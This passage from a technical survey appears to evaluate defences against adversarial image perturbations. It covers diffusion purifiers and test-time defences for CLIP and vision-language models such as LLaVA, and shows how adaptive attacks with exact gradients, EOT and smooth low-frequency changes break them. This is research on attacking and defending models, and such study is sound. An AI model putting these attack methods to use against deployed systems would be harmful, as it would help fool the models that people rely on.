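The third step replaces ten computationally intensive backward passes with one. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure classified 31.05% of images correctly in all ten runs, compared with 22.66% under DiffHammer.

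### Errors in the attack code

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code behind these tests and found mistakes in the gradients. Most came from attempts at checkpointing, a standard way to save memory. The attacker stores only the picture after each denoising step. On the way back, the attacker reruns one step at a time from the stored picture, computes the gradient through it and discards the internal values. This gives the exact gradient if the second run matches the first, and several things prevented that:

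- Rounding in a widely used software library could make the second run use slightly different noise levels.
- Some code did not reuse the same random noise, which matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on it.
- Code for guided purifiers left out the route by which the incoming image affects the result through the guidance.
- Some attacks averaged too few random runs, so their gradients were unreliable.

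Kassis and colleagues corrected these problems and first repeated the old test with one run per image. DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05%, down from 62.11% in an earlier test by Liu and colleagues. The new figure is close to Lee and Kim's 46.84% and the 45.83% in *ADBM*, which also used full gradients with PGD and EOT.

They then proposed a fairer version of the defence, which purifies several copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The table compares published scores with later ones, all under $L_\infty$ attacks. Lee and Kim's tests used PGD with EOT and one run per image. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with exact gradients. They used ten copies per image, except with MimicDiffusion, where they used 128, and on ImageNet, where they used eight.

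| Defence | Dataset, budget | Earlier score and attack | Lee and Kim | Kassis and colleagues, majority vote | Kassis and colleagues, no run wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64%, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 46.84% | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.59%, BPDA | 24.06% | 16.80% | 7.03% |
| MimicDiffusion | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.67%, defence-aware attack with faulty gradients | – | 25.78% | 2.73% |
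| DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.39%, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | – | 29.69% | 12.11% |

For the first two defences, Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than Lee and Kim did, so those columns are not exactly comparable.

MimicDiffusion had the largest fall. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through it needs second derivatives. Standard software switches these off by default, so the original test attacked the defence without a meaningful gradient.

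The last column should be read with some caution. Kassis and colleagues purified ten copies at every step of a 100-step attack and stopped as soon as one copy was misclassified. An image survived only if it was classified correctly in all 1,000 random runs. If a run has a 0.5% chance of an ordinary mistake, an image has about a 5% chance of failing in ten runs, but a 99% chance in 1,000. The majority vote is much less sensitive to such mistakes, so it is better evidence of what the attack achieved.

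Kassis and colleagues also dispute the need for DiffHammer's selective method. With exact gradients and a majority vote, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28% and the ordinary attack reduced it to 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80% for the ordinary attack. It did better against DiffPure when one wrong run counted as a successful attack, leaving 10.16% compared with 17.19%. An attack aimed at only some of the runs might be expected to do better on this measure, although Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance.

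### Smooth changes that survive denoising

The attacks described above change each pixel separately, which tends to produce fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes, spread over neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a series of blurring filters and adjusts their weights separately at every pixel until the purified image fools the classifier. They limit the change with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, instead of a norm.

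Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0% on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was still only 0.78%. The attack may change some pixels by more than 8/255, so these results concern a different threat from the scores in the table and do not replace them. Smoothing defences are poorly suited to this threat because they mainly remove fine patterns.

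*TARO* (2026) confirmed the finding for a newer diffusion model. The low-frequency attack reduced both DiffPure and one-step denoising to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified diffusion denoising also uses one-step denoising, but its guarantees cover only small $L_2$ changes. *TARO*'s proposed defence was substantially more robust under the same attack. It also withstood images made to defeat DiffPure, but that is a weaker test because those images were not designed against the new defence.

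### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier, which cleans the image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last two, and combines ten such runs. Under PGD with EOT, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, nine points higher than DiffPure's, but adversarially trained networks of the same design reached about 66%. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best of three adversarially trained networks.

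Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise. In their CIFAR-10 experiments the best level had a standard deviation of 16, many times the whole range of pixel values, so a denoiser working alone would produce a picture of something else. They prevent this by mixing a target picture $\bar{x}$ into each of the early denoising steps:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,\hat{x}_{\text{denoised}} + w\,\bar{x}, \qquad \bar{x} = x_a + r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

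The target is the input image moved a random distance $r$ in a random direction $v$. The weight $w$ shrinks as the noise falls and reaches zero before the last steps, so they run without correction.

Nguyen and colleagues intended the random shift to keep the result away from the attacked image. But they recommend a maximum distance of 0.5 to 0.6, while an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an $L_2$ distance of 1.7, so the target still contains nearly all of the attacker's change. The final, uncorrected steps probably remove most of that change, since robust accuracy fell almost to zero when they kept the correction on until the end.

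On ImageNet, NADD scored 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.23% on clean images. It took 1.08 seconds per image on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method. The speed is a clear improvement. The robustness record is much less certain, for several reasons:

- With 512 test images, the margin of error is about 4 points, twice the lead over Lee and Kim's method.
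- The scores it lists for DiffPure and for Lee and Kim's method match those that Lee and Kim measured with PGD and EOT, not AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD itself scored 71.09% under AutoAttack but only 59.52% under PGD with EOT.
- Nguyen and colleagues did not report majority votes or repeated runs.

NADD also claims to outperform the best adversarial training, but it compares against only four older networks, the best of which scored 39.11%. In 2023, RobustBench already listed larger adversarially trained networks that scored above 55% at this budget. On CIFAR-10, NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack but trails it by 6.5 points under PGD with EOT, the attack that Lee and Kim recommend for random purifiers.

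### Removing the perturbation or hiding from the attack

Nie and colleagues attributed DiffPure's effect to noise washing out the perturbation and the model then restoring the picture. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) disputes this. It tests purifiers against an attacker who also knows their random choices, and concludes that they rely on randomness to evade attacks and "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations". *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* takes a position in between. It maps how purifiers respond to small changes and finds that they often weaken or redirect a perturbation but rarely restore the original response.

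Randomness in the denoising steps is probably less important than a 2022 experiment suggested. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from these steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Later tests with better gradients found a much smaller difference. Lee and Kim measured 44.77% for a random denoiser with 100 noise steps and 37.15% for a non-random one. With 200 steps, the non-random one was slightly ahead, at 51.29% to 50.43%. Much of the original 31-point gap probably arose because the attack worked poorly when the denoising steps contained noise. Both versions kept the noise added at the start, so these experiments don't rule out a role for it.

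*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes the concern that randomness in diffusion models causes gradient masking. But randomness can also actually make a classifier more robust, as it does in randomised smoothing.

The 39.45% accuracy that DiffPure kept with a majority vote may come partly from real robustness and partly from a weak attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps almost no accuracy under attack at 8/255, so purification and voting together have some effect that an attack with exact gradients did not remove. Kassis and colleagues attribute this effect to the purifier's noise, which dilutes changes to individual pixels. However, their attack averaged only ten runs per step, which may be too few for a defence this random. Repeating the attack with 20, 50 and 100 runs per step, against a vote over a large fixed number of copies, would show whether accuracy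 levels off or keeps falling.

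## Smoothing for vision-language models, 2025 to 2026

A vision-language model takes an image and text, and can describe the image or answer questions about it. Small adversarial changes to the image fool these models as they fool classifiers, but retraining is a less attractive remedy because the models are large and training them to resist attacks can damage their existing abilities. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) tested a version of the open model LLaVA that other researchers had trained for robustness. It scored 25.3% on questions about the text in clean photographs, compared with 48.6% for ordinary LLaVA.

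A diffusion purifier avoids retraining but adds a second large network. A smoothing filter needs neither, so researchers are using simple filters again, often combined with other small changes to the image.

### From an image to a score

Many vision-language models use CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. CLIP can then classify images without being trained for that task. To choose between "cat" and "dog", it compares the image's embedding with those of "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closer one.

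LLaVA-1.5 passes the output of CLIP's image network to a language model, which writes the answer. The image network first cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide, so a 336 × 336 pixel picture gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The network then multiplies the colour values in every patch by the same matrix of weights, adds a code for the patch's position, and processes all the patches together.

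An image can have many correct captions, so the usual score, CIDEr, compares the words and short phrases in the model's caption with those in captions that people wrote for the same image. It gives rarer phrases more weight. CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100. For questions, the score measures how well the model's answer agrees with people's answers.

An untargeted attack changes the image to raise the model's loss on one of these reference captions or answers. Chen, Ouyang and Wu attacked 500 images from each dataset. They ran up to five rounds of Auto-PGD on each image, each with 100 steps and a different reference, and kept the lowest score.

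### A filter followed by a small movement

SmoothShift first smooths the image with one of three filters, chosen at random with random settings. One is the bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour. Another is the guided filter, which uses the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the window around each pixel value $u$:

$$\text{output} = M(a)\,u + M\big((1-a)\,m\big), \qquad a = \frac{v}{v+\gamma}.$$

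Here $M$ averages over a window, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.01 and an attacker has added a checkerboard of ±4/255 to a flat area. The variance there is about 0.00025, so $a$ is 0.024 and the filter removes almost all of the checkerboard. In a window split evenly by an edge between pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.09 and $a$ is 0.9, so the edge keeps most of its contrast.

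The third filter, local similarity averaging, replaces each value with the average of the neighbours that differ from it by less than a threshold. Like the bilateral filter, it smooths a faint checkerboard but leaves a single very bright pixel unchanged.

SmoothShift then slightly rotates, rescales, or shifts the smoothed picture. The shift is both sideways and vertical, and pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. The vision-language model runs only once, on the result.

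Chen, Ouyang and Wu removed each part in turn to find out which mattered more. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, a captioning dataset, and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The attacks were not adapted to the defence.

| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.13 | 14.95 | 48.61% | 10.92% |
| Smoothing only | 114.84 | 65.30 | 47.94% | 29.22% |
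| Movement only | 114.66 | 93.95 | 46.77% | 40.38% |
| Both | 114.25 | 101.94 | 45.78% | 42.42% |

Movement alone did much better than smoothing alone. Adding smoothing to movement raised the score by another eight points on COCO but only two on TextVQA, where it also lowered the score on clean images by one point. Reading small letters depends on fine detail, which smoothing tends to remove.

### Why a shift of 14 pixels helps much less

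An attack computed on LLaVA matches each pixel's change to the weight applied at that pixel's position in its patch. Suppose each patch is a row of four pixels with weights $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, and an attacker adds the changes $(d, d, -d, -d)$ to every patch. Each patch's output rises by $4d$. If the picture then moves one pixel to the right, the changes in each patch become $(-d, d, d, -d)$ and their effects cancel. If it moves four pixels instead, each patch again contains $(d, d, -d, -d)$ and the full effect returns.

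On LLaVA-1.5, small shifts likewise restored much of the model's performance, but the benefit dropped sharply at exactly 14 and 28 pixels, which are one and two patch widths. Shifts of these sizes move whole patches to new positions without changing how the pixels line up inside them. The benefit also dipped clearly at one and two patch widths on two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, while accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable.

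This is good evidence that the attacks depend on patch alignment, but it does not show that attacks must depend on it. These attacks were computed for an unshifted image. When Chen, Ouyang and Wu computed attacks for a particular shift, the attacks worked best if the defence used the same shift, and usually less well if it used another.

A random shift is therefore a weak secret key, as is a filter's window size. With patches 14 pixels wide, whole-pixel shifts allow only 14 × 14 = 196 alignments between the picture and the patch grid, though rotation and rescaling add more.

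### Old defences in the new test

SmoothShift scored higher than every other defence in the main comparison, on all four LLaVA datasets at both 2/255 and 4/255. It also came first on the two newer models. At 4/255 it raised TextVQA accuracy from 4.4% to 56.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 18.3% to 67.2% on InternVL3.5-4B. The table gives some of the LLaVA results at 4/255.

| Defence | COCO | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
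| None | 14.95 | 10.92% |
| ET3 | 23.90 | 14.38% |
| Test-time counterattacks | 37.04 | 15.20% |
| BaRT | 50.85 | 23.30% |
| Contrastive spectral rectification | 71.27 | 24.18% |
| Total variation minimisation | 81.70 | 33.60% |
| SmoothShift | 101.94 | 42.42% |

Total variation minimisation, a 2017 defence that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, beat three defences from 2025 and 2026 here. BaRT, a randomised defence that researchers have also broken, beat two of those three. All these scores come from attacks on the undefended model, so they do not show which defences would withstand an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

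The results at larger budgets are a further reason for caution. At 32/255, eight times the usual budget, SmoothShift still scored 61.88 on COCO, compared with 1.70 without a defence. An attacker with that budget can change much of the picture, so the high score probably means that the attack used its budget on patterns that the defence removes.

### Attacks computed through SmoothShift

Chen, Ouyang and Wu also ran a defence-aware attack on TextVQA. Most of SmoothShift has usable gradients, which the attack used. The attack needed BPDA only for local similarity averaging, where a neighbour is either included or left out. It used EOT for the random choices of filter and movement.

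Under this attack, accuracy generally fell as the attacker averaged over more random settings, but it stayed above the undefended model's at both budgets. Attacking through the real filters is a much better test than most defences in this area have had, and the result suggests that SmoothShift gives some protection against an informed attacker. However, the undefended model's accuracy at 4/255 was only 10.92%, so a defended model could exceed that and still answer most questions incorrectly.

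The attack on the undefended model may also have been weak. Mirza and colleagues, who developed ET3, attacked the same version of LLaVA at the same budget, using a similar procedure with an extra final round that started from the best image found so far. They reduced its COCO score to 2.7 and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, to 0.0%, compared with 14.95 and 30.34% in the SmoothShift experiments. If the defence-aware attack has the same weakness, SmoothShift's reported accuracy under that attack is also too high.

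Several further tests would help to settle this:

- Run the attack for 1,000 steps or more, since long runs of PGD broke many earlier random defences.
- Keep increasing the number of random settings until accuracy levels off. The largest number tried was 20, and that run reused part of an earlier attack.
- Submit each attacked image ten times with new random settings. Chen, Ouyang and Wu drew one setting per image and kept it for all five rounds.
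- Attack SmoothShift in front of an image network trained for robustness. It did well there against attacks that ignored it, and such networks helped ET3 against informed attacks.

Another useful test would restrict the attacker to changes that vary slowly across the picture. Neither a filter nor a shift of three pixels alters such changes much, and similar attacks had already defeated diffusion purifiers. But slow changes may need a larger budget. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that against CLIP they needed about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns did at 2/255. A defence that leaves the attacker only slow patterns could therefore give real protection at small budgets, though how much depends on whether an attacker can find finer patterns that survive the defence.

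### Repairing what CLIP receives

Other test-time defences for CLIP adjust the image or the text separately for each input.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposed test-time counterattacks. They noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, which they call "false stability". Their defence adds noise and measures how far the embedding moves. If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its length, the defence treats the image as clean and leaves the noise in place without changing the image further. Otherwise it takes a few PGD steps to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, while changing no pixel by more than 4/255.

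The counterattack does not require a label, but it also cannot identify which direction leads back to the right answer. On 16 datasets, it raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% under attacks at 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knew about the defence might break it, and they formulated a suitable attack but reported no results for it.

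Contrastive spectral rectification uses a blurred copy of the image as a guide. If the embeddings of the image and its blurred copy have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, the defence leaves the image alone. Otherwise it takes three gradient steps to find a small change $\delta$ that makes

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

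as large as possible. Here $f$ computes the embedding, $x_{\text{low}}$ is the blurred copy, and sim is cosine similarity. The first term pulls the image towards its blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from the version that arrived. The aim is to keep fine detail that the blurred copy has lost.

Test-time prompt tuning changes the text instead. R-TPT, by Sheng and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the image. CLIP compares these copies with text whose wording is represented by a few learned numbers, and R-TPT adjusts those numbers to make CLIP's predictions more confident. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose features resemble those of other copies.

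Nie, Zhang and colleagues compared these defences using attacks that maximise CLIP's own loss. The AutoAttack column covers six datasets of everyday objects, and the two columns before it cover all 16 datasets.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3 ms |
| Blurring only | 56.7% | 34.5% | 30.8% | – |
| Test-time counterattacks | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 35 ms |
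| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 28.4% | 176 ms |
| Contrastive spectral rectification | 62.9% | 58.1% | 66.4% | 15 ms |

Blurring alone did better than counterattacks in both tests, and slightly better than R-TPT under AutoAttack on these six datasets. On finer distinctions, such as between breeds of pet or models of car, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 8.2% with blurring, compared with 42.8% with R-TPT.

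Contrastive spectral rectification did not keep its lead on every model. When Chen, Ouyang and Wu tried it on Qwen3.5-4B at 4/255, TextVQA accuracy was 4.9%, compared with 4.4% without a defence. The defence's settings came from experiments with CLIP, so they may have been wrong for Qwen.

### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

On several datasets, contrastive spectral rectification classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken, its accuracy was 22.9% on attacked images and 16.6% on clean ones. An attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged.

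Su and Balogh (2025) investigated an even larger effect in their own defence, ATAC, which compares an image's embedding with those of a mirrored copy and four rotated copies. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, ATAC uses their average to correct the embedding. Over 13 datasets, it scored 80.9% on images attacked at 4/255 and only 60.2% on clean ones.

Their explanation is that an untargeted attack uses the correct label to push the embedding directly away from the right class, so a defence that can estimate the direction of the push can reverse it.

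ATAC's accuracy over six datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7% under an attack with a budget of 127.5/255. That budget is large enough to turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. A targeted attack at 4/255, which aims at a wrong label and does not use the right one, reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

Contrastive spectral rectification shows the same pattern on ImageNet, with 60.1% accuracy under untargeted AutoAttack at 4/255 but 45.0% under the targeted version. The targeted images are also valid untargeted attacks, so 45.0% is the better estimate of its robustness, even against an attacker who knows nothing about the defence.

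### Defence-aware tests by other groups

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) refines the decision about when to correct an image. It describes attacking CLIP without the defence as the field's standard white-box evaluation, and justifies this by assuming that attackers can download the public model but do not know what the operator has added. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that existing defences lose accuracy sharply as attacks get stronger. It varies the strength of its correction by comparing how far weak and strong noise move an image's embedding.

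Few groups seem to have re-tested these defences with attacks that take them into account. Su and Balogh did so for test-time counterattacks, on six datasets with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Their most effective attack kept the embeddings of the image and its counterattacked version close together, so the counterattack had little effect. Average accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Su and Balogh were promoting a rival defence, so they had a reason to want ATAC to score low. But they also attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, and its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 7.2%. They describe the remaining accuracy as "nontrivial robustness". It is higher than the accuracy the counterattacks retained, but less than a tenth of ATAC's original figure.

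The same thing happened to SAFER, a defence for image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to the images they receive. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, designed it to make four copies of each image, each blurred or stripped of fine detail. SAFER then discards whichever of the five images, including the original, agrees least with the others and combines the predictions for the rest. The classifier uses the combined prediction to adjust itself.

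Koziak and Guo mainly tested SAFER against adversarial images made on a different network, with a budget of 8/255. On pictures of paintings, SAFER raised the accuracy of one self-adjusting classifier from 5.0% to 71.7%. They then attacked SAFER itself with EOT. One random draw per step cut accuracy from 80–84% to 13–18%, and eight draws cut it to 6–7%. Changing how SAFER combined the copies made little difference, so they concluded that the weakness came from relying on random alterations at all. They call a fully defence-aware attacker "an open and important challenge" for defences of this kind.
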